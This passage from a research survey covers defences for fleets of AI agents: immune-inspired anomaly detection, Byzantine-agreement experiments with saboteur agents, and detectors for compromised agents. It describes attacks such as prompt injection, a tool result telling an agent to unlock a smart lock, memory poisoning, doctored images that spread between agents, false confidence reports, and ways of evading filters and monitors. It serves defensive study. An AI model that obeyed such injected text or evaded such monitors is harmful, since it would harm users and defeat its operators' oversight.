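If every site used the same detectors, an attacker who found a way past them at one site could use it at all the others. Forrest and colleagues therefore give each copy of the protected system its own random set. Similarly, the molecules that present protein fragments to T cells vary greatly from person to person.

If each site misses a change with probability *Pf* and the sites' detectors are independent, the chance that *n* sites all miss it is *Pf*^*n*. A site with 100 detectors missed the single changed instruction 24 percent of the time, so five such sites would all miss it about 0.08 percent of the time.

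A fleet operator could do something similar by drawing each instance's checks at random from a large secret pool. Suppose an attack text reaches 1,000 instances, and any one set of checks has a 10 percent chance of missing it. If the whole fleet shares one set, there is a 10 percent chance that every instance misses the attack, and an attacker who can practise against one instance can raise that chance. If each instance has an independently drawn set, about 100 instances miss the attack and the other 900 raise an alarm.

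This kind of diversity protects the fleet better than it protects any one instance. An attacker who needs only the instance that holds a publishing key still has a 10 percent chance of getting past its checks. The sets of checks also have to fail independently, and ten monitoring prompts for one model may not. The instances themselves still share their weaknesses.

### Profiles of a program's behaviour

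Negative selection suits files because they rarely change. An agent's context changes at every step, so its actions may be better to profile. *A Sense of Self for Unix Processes* (Forrest, Hofmeyr and colleagues, 1996) profiled ordinary programs by their *system calls*, which are requests to the operating system to do something, such as open a file or start another program. The paper defined a program's normal behaviour by which calls occur close together. For example, if a mail program normally opens a file, reads it and closes it, then opening a file and starting a command shell would stand out.

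This definition was stable while standard Unix programs ran normally, and it detected several common intrusions involving the mail program sendmail and the printing program lpr. An ordinary program repeats a fairly small set of short sequences, so a defender can store the normal sequences and flag any others, without generating random detectors.

*Intrusion Detection using Sequences of System Calls* (Hofmeyr, Forrest and Somayaji, 1998) describes two methods used to collect normal sequences. Putting a program through as many of its normal uses as possible gives clean data but may leave out legitimate uses, which will then cause false alarms. Recording the program while people use it captures what they really do, but may also record an intrusion as normal.

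Hofmeyr and Forrest also applied negative selection to connections between computers on a local network. Each computer had its own random detectors, and a new detector could raise alarms only after a trial period in which it matched no traffic. Detectors had limited lifetimes, so new ones that had passed a more recent trial kept replacing the old.

When an alarm goes off, a monitor can slow an AI instance down before anyone decides whether to quarantine it. In *Automated Response Using System-Call Delays*, Somayaji and Forrest describe pH, a system that monitors every running program on a computer and delays or aborts system calls that look abnormal. Delaying an AI instance's tool calls would similarly limit the damage while somebody checks the instance, and a false alarm would only delay its work.

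### Responding to damage

Unusual behaviour is often harmless. In the 1990s the immunologist Polly Matzinger proposed *danger theory*, which holds that immune responses depend less on whether something is foreign than on whether it does damage. The body usually tolerates food, for instance, although food is foreign. Matzinger argued that injured cells release danger signals, which start the response.

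*Dendritic cells* connect the signals to a suspect by collecting protein fragments in the tissue, along with signs of danger or safety, and carrying the fragments to T cells. The dendritic cell algorithm, which computer scientists developed in the 2000s, imitates them with many small data collectors. Over some period, each collector records which items are active and adds up the signals of danger and safety. Once it has enough signal, it labels all the items it recorded "dangerous" or "safe", depending on which signals were stronger. An item's score is the share of its labels that are "dangerous".

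In a fleet, the items would be instances, and the danger signals might be failed payments, mass deletions or complaints. Suppose 10 percent of all collectors report danger, but one instance appears in 20 collectors and 15 of them report danger. Its score of 75 percent suggests a connection with the damage, but somebody could have sent that instance to repair the damage.

This might have caught Yue's agent, since bulk deletion can count as a danger signal even if each deletion is ordinary. But some damage has to happen first, and not all damage produces a signal. For example, an instance that sends a secret key to an outsider breaks nothing at the time. The operator also has to choose the signals in advance, and may not think of the right ones.

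### Objections to negative selection

Thomas Stibor and co-authors published a series of criticisms in 2005. In one of them, *On the Appropriateness of Negative Selection defined over Hamming Shape-Space*, Stibor, Timmis and Eckert argue that researchers had copied the biological principle too naively and that it does not suit network intrusion detection.

Two further papers tested a version of negative selection in which each item is a point defined by several measurements and each detector covers a region of the space. *A Comparative Study of Real-Valued Negative Selection to Statistical Anomaly Detection Techniques* (Stibor, Timmis and Eckert, 2005) found that its detection rate could not compete with that of statistical methods on KDD, a data set of network connections with many measurements each. *Is Negative Selection Appropriate for Anomaly Detection?* (Stibor, Mohr and colleagues,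 2005) found that it needed examples of both normal and abnormal items to be accurate. This removes much of its appeal, because it was meant to learn from normal items alone. A one-class support vector machine, a standard method that draws a boundary around the normal data, needed only normal items.

Part of the trouble with many measurements is probably geometric. A circle that just fits inside a square covers 79 percent of it, but a ball that just fits inside a ten-dimensional cube fills only 0.25 percent. Covering most of the space with round detectors therefore takes a great many of them.

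The replies deal with data in the form of strings. Elberfeld and Textor (2011), in *Negative selection algorithms on strings with efficient training and linear-time classification*, showed that software can produce the same classifications as a set of detectors would, without generating any. The software builds a compact data structure from the normal samples and uses it to recognise the strings a detector would have matched. Increasing the samples from 100 to 500 then multiplies the work by about five, whereas the earlier example needed more than 3,000 times as many candidates. Textor (2012), in *A comparative study of negative selection based anomaly detection in sequence data*, found that negative selection did slightly better on average than each of several rival methods across 14 real-world data sets.

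The two sides tested different kinds of data, so both may be right. An agent's sequence of tool calls is a string, and negative selection may work reasonably well on it. Response times, error counts and similar measurements together form a point in a many-dimensional space, and for that kind of data the results of Stibor and colleagues favour ordinary statistical methods.

The objection that normal behaviour changes is harder to answer. Forrest and colleagues thought their method most relevant to data that stay fairly stable. Replacing old detectors, as Hofmeyr and Forrest did, lets a profile follow gradual change, but it will follow a gradual fault too. If a fleet drifts a little each week, each week's new detectors will treat the drift up to that point as normal. A new model or system prompt, by contrast, changes every instance at once, and the whole fleet may look abnormal until the operator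 has collected new data.

### Immune-style defences for AI agents

In 2025 and 2026, researchers proposed several immune-style defences for language-model agents. Those with experimental results mostly imitate vaccination or immune memory (the body's faster response to a germ it has met before), and they don't use negative selection.

*AgentAntibody* (Weng, Feng and colleagues, 2026) presents a defence against prompt injection that keeps a library of "antibodies" for each user. When the user reports a harmful action that the defence missed, it adds an antibody describing what the injected text was meant to make the agent do, what form of persuasion it used (a claim of authority, for example) and how it related to the task. The description leaves out names and addresses so that it can match later attacks with different details. Each antibody also specifies a response, such as ignoring one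 passage or asking the user to confirm.

With a library that started empty, the overall share of successful attacks fell from 35.0 percent after five attacks to 6.1 percent after 80, when the library held only 2.44 antibodies on average. On a benchmark of requests that fit the user's task but break an unstated rule, 2.5 percent of attacks succeeded. When the library instead stored the exact text of past attacks, every attack on that benchmark succeeded. The agent completed 99 percent of its legitimate tasks on the same benchmark with targeted responses, but 21 percent when the defence stopped the whole task after every match.

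This algorithm has results only for single agents, not for a fleet. If instances shared a library, an entry from one successful attack might be enough to protect all of them, but a wrong entry would also reach every instance.

Leng, Zhang and Zhang (2025) model jailbreak detection on immune memory in *Immunity Memory-Based Jailbreak Detection*. Their detector compares a model's internal activity on a new prompt with stored activity from earlier attacks and harmless prompts. Two AI agents then simulate a response and check it. The abstract gives an accuracy of 98 percent, but the averages over six kinds of attack range from 74 to 94 percent, depending on the model. For attacks in Zulu, accuracy was 19 percent on two of the five models.

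*Cowpox* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to a fleet of clones. It simulated 128 agents that all used one model and exchanged images as they chatted in pairs. An attacker put a doctored image into one agent's memory. The image made agents produce harmful text, and it ranked so high in their memory searches that they kept choosing it and passing it on. Four of the agents could detect harmful output and respond by making a harmless image that ranked even higher. This "cure" spread through the group and displaced the doctored image.

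At the peak, between 55 and 78 percent of the agents were behaving abnormally, depending on the attack. By round 50 this had fallen to about 3 percent or less, compared with 94 to 99 percent without the defence. However, the attack had reached 84 to 92 percent of the agents at least once by round 32, so the method is much better at recovery than at prevention. The cure also spreads only because every agent will store and pass on a high-ranking image, which is the same weakness the attack relies on.

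"Vaccination" can also mean the much simpler method of giving an agent a false memory of having safely refused a malicious instruction. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes an experiment with seven agents in a simulated chemical laboratory, where malicious instructions passing between agents could cause an explosion. It reports that the share of runs without an explosion rose from 76.7 to 83.3 percent when each agent had the false memory, and to 90.0 percent when the agent also remembered warning the others. The agents accepted harmless but unusual requests about as often as before. The method amounts to putting a good example in the context, so it borrows little from biology beyond the name.

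*Test-Time Immunization* (2025) describes a method that trains the model, while it is in use, to refuse the jailbreaks that a detector finds. If a whole fleet used the retrained weights, an attack on one instance would help protect them all. But if the detector mistook a harmless request for a jailbreak, every instance might learn to refuse it.

In *Agent-Native Immune System*, Shen, Chang and colleagues (2026) offer an analogy and a design, and say they have not yet run large-scale experiments. Their design has six layers, from secure hardware to agents that send each other vaccines. They also propose a useful measure, the *autoimmunity rate*, which is the share of harmless actions that a defence blocks, and suggest a limit of 1 to 5 percent. Even at 1 percent, a healthy instance that takes 100 actions would have a 63 percent chance of at least one wrongful block, if the errors are independent.

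### What counts as "self" when every instance is a clone

The weights are a poor definition of self, because a compromised or drifted instance usually has the same weights as every other instance. An ordinary checksum can detect altered weights. Similarly, a cell infected by a virus still has the body's own genes, and T cells recognise it by the fragments of viral protein on its surface. The equivalent in a compromised instance would be the foreign text in its context or memory.

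*PropGuard* (2026) looks for such text by comparing agents that are working on the same question. It instructs an AI analyst to check whether some agents' memories contain extra passages while others contain only the question, since the agents with extra passages have probably been poisoned. This is a good use of clones, but it needs several instances on the same job, because nearly all instances doing different jobs hold text that the others don't.

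Another option is to define self by where a message came from. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (Banu, 2026) labels each message with its origin, and nothing in the message's content can raise its trust level. The malicious issue title in the Cline case would have stayed untrusted whatever its wording. Labels suit varied tasks because they don't depend on what is usual. However, Banu offers mainly a formal argument with a software implementation, which doesn't establish how often attacks on real agents would fail. Labels also don't help with a drifted instance, whose context may contain nothing foreign.

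For drift, the operator has to examine behaviour. *Your Agent Has a Genome* (2026) adapts system-call profiling to AI agents by encoding their work as a sequence made up of four letters. X stands for looking at something new, V for checking earlier work, P for planning and E for everything else, such as writing files and running commands. This encoding leaves out a lot. For example, deleting email in bulk produces a long run of E's whether or not the owner has approved it. The model also assigns the letter P itself, so a compromised instance could misreport it.

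More detailed profiles depend on the type of task. *SAIGuard* (2026) simulates how messages will affect a group of agents and compares the result with patterns learned from harmless runs. *TraceAegis* (2025) detects abnormal behaviour from records of an agent's actions. It reached an F1 score above 0.94 (1 means no missed attacks and no false alarms), but it needed labelled templates for every scenario, according to *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (2026). A fleet that handles thousands of similar billing questions could supply such templates. But a general coding agent constantly gets new kinds of request, so a detector trained on past work may flag many of them.

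The right profile may even differ between users. Weng and colleagues' antibodies are each specific to one user, because one person may be happy for an agent to send an internal report to an outsider, while another would want it to ask first. But the more narrowly an operator defines normal, the less data there is to learn it from. If 10,000 instances are spread evenly over 2,000 combinations of task and user, each profile is learned from only five instances, and one bad instance would supply a fifth of the data the detector treats as normal.

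## Experiments: can AI agents agree when some are faulty?

Fault-tolerant computing assumes that every healthy member of a group follows a fixed procedure exactly. Language-model agents get their procedure as written instructions, which they may follow loosely. Researchers have used two kinds of task to test how well groups of these agents reach agreement. In one, the agents must settle on a number, and any of several numbers is acceptable. In the other, they answer a question that has a correct answer. The results look contradictory, because groups often failed at the first task even with no faulty members, while groups with six faulty members out of seven did well at the second.

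### Agreeing on an arbitrary number

In *Can AI Agents Agree?* (Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer, 2026), each agent started with a random number between 0 and 50. In every round, each agent sent all the others a proposed number and a reason for it, then voted on whether to stop. A run succeeded if two thirds of the agents voted to stop within 50 rounds and all the honest agents held the same number, which had to be one that an honest agent had started with.

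The agents ran on Qwen3-8B or Qwen3-14B, two small open models, in groups of 4, 8 or 16. With no saboteurs, only 41.6 percent of 600 runs succeeded. The success rate was 67.4 percent with the larger model and 15.8 percent with the smaller one, so even larger models may do better. Groups of 16 succeeded less often than groups of 4. Just warning the agents that saboteurs might be present lowered the larger model's success rate from 75.4 to 59.1 percent.

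Berdoz and colleagues then added one to four saboteurs to eight honest agents on the larger model, running each setup 25 times. The 3*f* + 1 bound allows for up to three saboteurs alongside eight honest agents, yet a single one made the success rate collapse. The group usually ran out of time and rarely settled on a bad number. The stopping rule may be partly responsible, since saboteurs could vote to continue. With three or four saboteurs, all eight honest agents had to vote to stop in the same round.

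*Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI* (Anand and Pappas, 2026) reports the same weakness and tests a remedy from classical theory. The experiment used 15 honest agents running on Llama-3.2-3B, an even smaller model, again with every agent connected to every other. Some saboteurs pushed for high numbers and others for low ones, to split the group. Before each honest agent chose its next number, a filter discarded the *f* lowest and *f* highest proposals.

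Suppose *f* is 2 and an agent receives 2, 19, 22, 24, 25, 30 and 48. The filter removes 2, 19, 30 and 48, so the agent sees only 22, 24 and 25. The filter has removed two honest proposals along with the two extreme ones. But if there are at most *f* saboteurs, any of their numbers that remain must lie between two honest numbers, so they can't move the group's answer far.

In one set of tests with *f* set to 6, Anand and Pappas ran each condition ten times. Without the filter, the agents agreed in six of the ten runs with no saboteurs, three of ten with two saboteurs, and two of ten with four saboteurs. With the filter, they agreed in every run.

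The theory guarantees that a suitable procedure exists for up to seven saboteurs in this group. The filter still worked with more than seven because these saboteurs always proposed extreme numbers. Anand and Pappas note that saboteurs who proposed numbers within the honest agents' range could have evaded it.

### Six faulty agents out of seven

Zheng and colleagues report the most striking result in favour of AI agents. They put seven agents into several kinds of network, including a chain, a tree, a star and a complete network, in which every agent is connected to every other. One agent ran on GPT-4o-mini. The other six, labelled malicious in the paper, ran on the weaker GPT-3.5-turbo. The agents answered ten school arithmetic problems and ten harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to choke an opponent in judo.

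In the complete network, the group got nine of the ten arithmetic problems and eight of the ten harmless questions right. It got between seven and nine of the arithmetic problems right in every network, but only one of the harmless questions when a weak agent was at the centre of a star network. For comparison, groups of scripted agents, whose answers the researchers supplied, failed completely once more than two or three of the seven agents were faulty.

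However, the six "malicious" agents were often right. In the complete network, 44 of the agents' 70 first answers to the arithmetic problems were correct (62.86 percent). Even if the stronger agent got all ten right, the six weaker ones gave at least 34 correct answers out of 60, so the group probably began with a correct majority on many problems. The weaker agents made mistakes but weren't trying to mislead the others.

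### Weighting votes by confidence

Zheng and colleagues also designed a method that replaces equal votes with votes weighted by confidence:

1. Each agent answers the question and receives a confidence score between 0 and 1.
2. Each agent compares its score with those of its neighbours in the network, and adopts the answer of a neighbour with a higher score.
3. For each answer that remains, the method averages the scores of the agents supporting it.
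4. The answer with the highest average wins. If two answers tie, the one with more supporters wins.

Suppose six agents answer 40 with a confidence of 0.6 and one answers 35 with a confidence of 0.9. In a complete network, the six switch to 35, and the group is right if the confident agent was. The number of supporters matters only in a tie, so one agent can outweigh any number of others.

One way to get a confidence score is to have the agent state a number. With these scores, the result on the arithmetic problems in the complete network was 90 percent, the same as before. On the harmless questions, the group got three out of ten right, compared with eight in the earlier test without confidence scores.

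Alternatively, the score can be estimated by a *probe*, a small classifier trained to predict from a model's internal activity whether its answer is correct. For this version, the one good agent ran on Llama 3.1 and the six faulty ones on Llama 3. Zheng and colleagues chose questions that Llama 3.1 answered correctly and Llama 3 did not, so only the good agent began with the right answer. The method picked that answer every time in every network, even when 14 of 15 agents were faulty.

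The group's final answer could be right even when most of its members were still wrong. In a star network with a faulty agent at the centre, the final answer was always correct, but on average only two of the seven agents held it at the end.

A dishonest agent can easily exploit stated confidence. In *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*, Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026) added an adversary that gave wrong answers and always reported a confidence of 1.0. They tested it on 100 competition mathematics problems in a complete network with four strong agents and two weak ones. The strong agents' accuracy fell from 81 to 50 percent, which was lower than before they consulted the other agents.

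It is harder for an agent to fool the probe just by stating a number, but *Persuasion from Within* (2026) points out that the probe needs access to the internal activity of every agent, including the attacker. That is a serious problem in an open network of strangers. An operator that hosts its own fleet has this access, but a probe trained on honest mistakes may not recognise an instance that is deliberately following an outsider's instructions.

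### Filtering by the receiver's own judgement

Lee and colleagues propose that the agent receiving an answer should score it, so that the sender has no say. Their method, Self-Anchored Consensus, works as follows:

1. Each agent answers the question and scores its own answer from 0 to 1.
2. It sends the answer, without any score, to its neighbours.
3. It works through the problem again and scores each answer it has received.
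4. It looks at the answers that scored lower than its own and discards the lowest of them, up to a limit *F*.
5. It revises its answer in light of those that remain, and may keep its own.

The agents repeat steps 2 to 5 for a fixed number of rounds. If *F* is 3 and an agent scores its own answer at 0.7 and its neighbours' at 0.9, 0.8, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, it discards the last three. If every neighbour's answer scored at least 0.7, it would discard none.

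The table gives results for seven agents in a complete network after six rounds, with *F* set to 3. The first three tests had four strong agents, two weak ones and one adversary. The last test had four strong agents and three adversaries. The last three columns are percentages, and the last two of these show how often the final majority was right.

| Test | Strong model | Strong agents at the start | Stated confidence | Receiver's scores |
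|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 competition problems | GPT-4o-mini | 81 | 43 | 80 |
| 30 common-sense questions | GPT-5 | 83 | 17 | 83 |
| AIME 2025 (mathematics contest) | Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 74 | 0 | 77 |
| HMMT-25 (mathematics contest) | GPT-5.6-sol | 100 | 10 | 93 |

Receiver-side scoring protected the group much better than stated confidence did, but the group still performed only about as well as one strong agent working alone.

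In the last test, the discussion did slightly worse than a plain majority vote on the first answers would have. The four strong agents began with the right answer to every problem and the three adversaries were always wrong, so the vote would have been right every time. The discussion lowered accuracy to 93 percent and took 91 model calls per problem, compared with seven for the vote. An operator that can collect its instances' answers and count them itself may do better to skip the discussion.

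The method also depends on agents being able to judge answers. Lee and colleagues note that an overconfident agent may give correct answers low scores, discard them and stay wrong. The adversaries in their experiments may have been unusually easy to recognise, since each sent a weak model's answer to a different question. A plausible solution with one subtle error would be a harder test.

### A panel of evaluators

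In the methods above, agents judge each other's answers while revising their own. Jo and Park (2025), in *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents*, assign answering and judging to separate agents. Worker agents answer a question without consulting each other, and evaluator agents then score every answer on five criteria, such as factual accuracy and logic. The system has no leader. In earlier systems of this kind, a leader proposed one answer for a vote, so several faulty leaders in a row could delay the group.

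The evaluators combine their scores with a *geometric median*. Each evaluator's five scores for an answer define a point, and the geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to these points. Like an ordinary median, it moves less than an average when a few scores are extreme. The answer with the best combined score wins.

The workers ran on models from the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families, and the evaluators ran on stronger ones, including Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-o3. The system answered 71 of 100 multiple-choice questions correctly. Jo and Park compare this with 64 and 50 for two kinds of voting under a leader. They didn't run those two systems, but assumed that the leader always proposed the worst answer that could still win enough votes.

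One experiment tested resistance to faults on a single question, with nine honest workers and one faulty one. It added faulty evaluators to a panel of eight honest ones. The faulty evaluators gave the faulty worker's answer 100 points and all the others zero. The system still chose a good answer with six faulty evaluators but chose the faulty worker's answer with seven, although honest evaluators were still a majority. If the honest evaluators' scores stayed as they were in the published example, a plain average would have failed with six, so using the median let the system tolerate only one more faulty evaluator.

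### Why the one-third bound still stands

Six faulty evaluators out of 14 is more than a third, and six faulty agents out of seven is far more, but neither result contradicts the theorem of Lamport and colleagues. Under that theorem, no procedure without signatures can *guarantee* agreement, whatever the faulty members do, if *f* members are faulty and the group has fewer than 3*f* + 1 members. Such a group can still succeed when its faulty members behave in particular ways.

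Jo and Park's system also avoids the conditions of the theorem. Its agents sign their messages, and a classical broadcast protocol ensures that all honest evaluators receive the same scores. They then do the same arithmetic on those scores, so they reach the same result. An honest majority can be enough in that setting, as the earlier theory predicts.

The test with six faulty agents out of seven left out most of what makes the Byzantine problem hard. The faulty agents did not lie or tell different peers different things. With only one good agent, no two good agents could disagree. In the confidence-weighted version, a central step also chose the group's answer, so that step acted as a trusted vote counter.

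The tasks also differ in whether an agent can check an answer by itself. One of the arithmetic problems describes a garden with ten yellow flowers, 80 percent more purple ones, and a quarter as many green flowers as yellow and purple together. An agent can work out that this makes 10 + 18 + 7 = 35 flowers and reject any other answer, however many peers support it. When a lieutenant hears conflicting reports of the commander's order, either order could be the true one, and the only evidence is what the others report. The number game is similar, since many numbers would be acceptable and the agents have to find out which one the others will choose.

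Fleets face both kinds of question. Instances can check whether a program passes its tests without trusting whoever wrote it. But they can't work out by reasoning which of two instances should edit a shared file, or whether Summer Yue had approved the deletion of an email. The number experiments suggest that an operator should settle such questions with ordinary software, such as a file lock or a record of approvals, rather than discussion among agents.

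The good agents in these groups usually ran on a stronger model than the faulty ones. A fleet lacks that advantage, even with checkable questions, because instances of one model have the same abilities and tend to make the same mistakes.

### Random outputs and the classical guarantees

In the agent security survey introduced earlier, Chu argues that classical guarantees are "inapplicable" to networks of language-model agents. One reason given is that classical methods assume deterministic behaviour, whereas these agents' outputs are partly random. According to the survey, Jo and Park "prove" that such agents need new verification methods that no classical protocol provides.

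Jo and Park's paper contains no such proof. It describes and tests a system that itself relies on a classical broadcast protocol. It mentions random outputs only as a challenge for future work on supplying data to blockchains. The survey's other reference for this point is the same paper, listed again with different authors.

The experiments with numbers don't support the claim either. The theorem shows that a suitable procedure exists, but agents improvising from a prompt don't follow it. Anand and Pappas describe their agents' failures as "not a contradiction of the theory", and a classical filter restored agreement even though the agents still chose their numbers partly at random.

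The claim does have a real difficulty behind it, though, because practical methods such as Castro and Liskov's need healthy replicas to return identical results, and two healthy agents seldom write identical text. In *Certifiable Semantic Agreement Among LLM Agents*, Xu, Ounis and colleagues (2026) tried comparing meanings instead. They converted each agent's reasoning into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and accepted reasoning whose vector lay within a set angle of the others.

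This failed for free text because honest agents' answers differed too much. Some attacks kept the honest verdict but corrupted the reasoning behind it, and 90 percent of the subtler ones fell within the accepted angle. A stricter output format reduced the spread among honest agents to a twentieth of what it had been, which made the corrupted reasoning stand out. This is a reason to ask instances in a fleet for short, structured answers wherever they have to agree.

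*Reaching Agreement Among Reasoning LLM Agents* (2025) points out that agents often revise their answers after reading those of their peers, so agreement may not last, and calls for a formal model that covers this. For many purposes, it is simpler to have each instance submit one signed answer and let ordinary software run the protocol on those answers. How the model produced an answer then does not affect the protocol's guarantee. The guarantee covers only which answer the group adopts, and that answer may still be wrong.

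Chu argues more convincingly that the number of compromised agents can grow as an attack spreads. This growth limits classical systems too, and it makes the speed of quarantine important.

### Right answers without removing the bad instance

The five studies that used number games or questions with correct answers measured whether the group agreed or answered correctly. None tested whether the group could identify and remove its faulty members, so they give no detection or false-alarm rates.

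A filter can help agents agree and still be poor at detecting faulty ones. In the test with *f* set to 6, Anand and Pappas's filter discarded 12 proposals in every round, even when all 15 agents were honest. As a detector, it would have had a false-alarm rate of about 80 percent. It still produced agreement in every run, because discarding a healthy agent's number for one round does no harm. Using the same filter to decide which instances to quarantine would shut down most of a healthy fleet.

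Self-Anchored Consensus also starts afresh each round, so an agent whose answer the others have just discarded stays in the group and keeps receiving their messages. This lets an agent that made an honest mistake correct itself, but a compromised instance would also keep its tools and credentials.

A failure to agree is weak evidence of a bad instance. If an operator had treated every failed run in the number game as a sign of sabotage, about 41 percent of entirely honest groups would have been wrongly flagged when using the larger model with the warning about saboteurs. A failed run also would not have shown which agent to remove.

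The scores that agents give each other are more promising, because each one concerns a particular agent. Jo and Park have the evaluators record their scores and suggest that these records could later guide changes in group membership, but they did not test this. In their published example, the faulty worker received a combined score of 28.5 out of 100 and every honest worker received more than 40, so a threshold of 40 would have flagged only the faulty worker. A slightly higher threshold would also have flagged two honest workers, who scored 42.0 and 43.5. The faulty workers in these tests were also fairly easy to notice, because they inserted advertisements into their answers and altered numbers.

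## Experiments: detectors that pick out the compromised agent

A group can reach the right answer without anyone learning which member was faulty. Since 2025, several research teams have built detectors that try to identify that member. Most teams test their detectors by having a few agents discuss a question over several rounds, planting an attack in some of the agents, and checking whether the detector flags the right ones.

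Most of the tests use three kinds of attack. In *prompt injection*, the attacked agent has instructions to argue for a wrong answer. In a *tool attack*, a tool returns text containing a hidden command. In *memory poisoning*, the agent's stored notes contain false statements. *When Agents Go Rogue* (Xu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) gives examples of the last two. In its tool attack, a note-taking app returns a note with a command to let a stranger in through the user's smart lock. In its memory poisoning example, a memory entry puts Groundhog Day on March 15.

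### Detectors that read the messages between agents

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *G-Safeguard*, treat the group as a network, in which each agent is a node and each channel between two agents is a link. Their detector runs after every round:

1. A small language model converts what each agent has said so far into a vector that represents its meaning. It does the same for the messages on each link.
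2. A *graph neural network* updates each agent's vector by combining it with the vectors of the agents that sent it messages, and with the messages themselves. Repeating this step brings in information from agents further away.
3. A classifier turns each agent's final vector into a probability that the agent is under attack.
4. The system cuts the outgoing links of every agent it considers risky. These agents can still receive messages but can't send any.

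The detector learns from conversations in which the researchers have labelled the attacked agents. Wang and colleagues trained it on groups of eight agents and used it unchanged on groups of 20 to 80. With no defence, 51 percent of the agents in a group of 65 gave wrong or malicious output after three rounds, compared to 12 percent with the detector. In a group of 80, the figures were 23 and 2 percent.

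Cutting links mostly stops an attack from spreading and does little to undo it. In one test on common-sense questions, 29 percent of the agents were wrong at the start. After three rounds, the share had risen to 49 percent in the undefended group and was still 29 percent in the defended one. The detector sometimes made things worse. When agents running on Claude 3.5 Haiku faced tool attacks, more of them misbehaved with the detector than without it in all four network shapes. In a chain, 29 percent misbehaved with the detector and 21 percent without it. One possible reason is that the detector silenced healthy agents whose messages would have helped the others.

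*GUARDIAN*, by Zhou, Wang and Yang, trains its detector without labelled attacks. Its graph has a separate node for each agent in each round, so it records how the conversation changes over time. A neural network compresses this graph into a much shorter description, then tries to rebuild from it what each agent said and who sent messages to whom. It rebuilds unusual patterns less accurately than ordinary ones, so a large error for an agent suggests that something is wrong with it. GUARDIAN removes the agent with the highest error score, at most one per round, and continues training on the conversation without it.

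Most of the tests used four agents. In some, the researchers attacked one agent in the first round. In others, they corrupted messages in transit, or introduced no errors and waited for an agent to make a false claim on its own. With one attacked agent and the older GPT-3.5-turbo, groups using GUARDIAN solved 52 percent of a set of math problems, compared with 44 percent for the best rival method and 32 percent for a plain debate. With GPT-4o, GUARDIAN's lead over the best rival shrank to about two percentage points.

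GUARDIAN detected more than 80 percent of the anomalies on average. Between 8 and 31 percent of the agents it removed were healthy, depending on the test. That is much better than chance, since picking one agent at random from a group of four with one bad member would remove a healthy agent 75 percent of the time. In tests with no attacker, accuracy fell from 56 percent with four agents to 46 percent with seven. The accuracy of a simpler variant that used only the current round rose from 49 to 53 percent over the same range, so using earlier rounds improved accuracy in small groups but reduced it in the largest.

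### Attackers and the agents they convert

An agent that hears a persuasive false claim may start to repeat it. In *INFA-GUARD*, Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2026) call such an agent *infected* if nobody attacked it directly and it changed from a right answer to a wrong one. When a defence dealt only with the original attackers, the share of bad output after three rounds was 11 percent higher in memory attacks and 30 percent higher in tool attacks than when the defence also dealt with infected agents.

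Their detector, INFA-Guard, also uses a graph neural network. For each agent, the network receives the latest message, the change since the previous round and the average over all rounds, so an agent that suddenly switches sides stands out. The network gives each agent two scores, one for being an attacker and one for being infected.

The detector then applies the rule that an agent can catch a false belief only from a neighbour. It rechecks any agent it has flagged as infected whose neighbours are all unflagged. If the nearest known attacker is more than two links away and the agent's score is not rising, the detector drops the flag. Otherwise it keeps the flag and also flags the most suspicious neighbour.

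INFA-Guard replaces an attacker with a copy of the agent that least resembles an attacker, including that agent's memory and tools. It keeps infected agents in the group but has a language model rewrite their replies. When GPT-4o-mini agents faced tool attacks, 67.5 percent misbehaved after three rounds with no defence, compared with 13.1 percent with G-Safeguard and 2.1 percent with INFA-Guard. In memory attacks, the figures were 38.3, 18.0 and 6.1 percent. The detector also worked without retraining in a group of 50, where it lowered the share of agents that misbehaved from 17 to 9 percent.

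Part of this gain may come from the rewriting. The rewriter was GPT-4o, a stronger model than the agents themselves, and it was instructed to give the correct answer. G-Safeguard only cuts links, so it did not have this advantage. INFA-Guard still beat G-Safeguard in memory attacks when the agents ran on Qwen3-235B, a much larger model, though by less (8.7 against 13.3 percent).

### Tracing influence back from the answer

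Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems Against Corruptions via Node Evaluation*, start from the group's final decision and work out how much each agent contributed to it:

1. A separate language model grades every message by how its recipient responded. The grade is 1 if the recipient adopted the message's view, −1 if it disagreed, and 0 if the message made little difference.
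2. In the last round, each agent scores 1 if its answer matches the group's final answer, and −1 if it doesn't.
3. For each earlier round, the method multiplies the grade of each message an agent sent by the recipient's score in the next round. The average of these products is the agent's score for that round.
4. It averages each agent's scores over all rounds and flags any agent whose result differs from the others' by at least 1.5 on average.

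Suppose five agents talk for two rounds, and one of them, A, argues for a wrong answer. The other four reject it and settle on the right one. In the last round, A scores −1 and the others score 1. These four all graded A's first-round messages −1, so A's first-round score is also −1. They agreed with one another, which gives them 1 for each of those messages. A graded them −1, but multiplying that by A's own score of −1 also gives 1. A therefore averages −1 and the others average 1, and the method flags A because of this gap of 2.

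An attack that succeeds quickly and completely may be harder to detect than one that fails. A successful attacker should stand out with a very high score, because every other agent ends up agreeing with it, but the other agents' scores can rise too. Suppose all four honest agents switch to attacker A's answer in the second round. A averages 1, while the others score −1 in the first round and 1 in the last, so they average 0. The gap is only 1, and the method misses A.

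In tests with GPT-4o and one corrupted agent, the method identified that agent 91 percent of the time in groups of five peer agents, and 93 percent of the time in groups of five with two extra reviewers. G-Safeguard identified it 87 and 89 percent of the time, respectively. The attack lowered the accuracy of the five peers from 89 to 76 percent. Blocking the flagged agent's messages raised accuracy to 86 percent with the method and 85 percent with G-Safeguard, so better detection made little difference to the answers.

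The 2026 version of the work, *Securing Multi-Agent Systems Against Corruptions via Node Contribution Backpropagation*, explains that the method identifies the bad member after the discussion ends. This is suitable for investigating a wrong decision. It would not help much with an instance that leaks a password while contributing sensibly to the discussion, because the leak does not affect the final answer.

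*PropGuard* follows the spread of an attack through the group in more detail. It keeps two records of every agent in every round. One contains only the agent's reply, and the other also contains the messages it received, its memory and the results from its tools. The search for the source has several stages:

1. A fast classifier scores the replies and picks the most suspicious ones as starting points.
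2. An inspector, a small language model trained for this search, reads the full record at a starting point. It then decides which neighbouring record to examine next, or whether to stop. The records it selects form a suspected path of spread.
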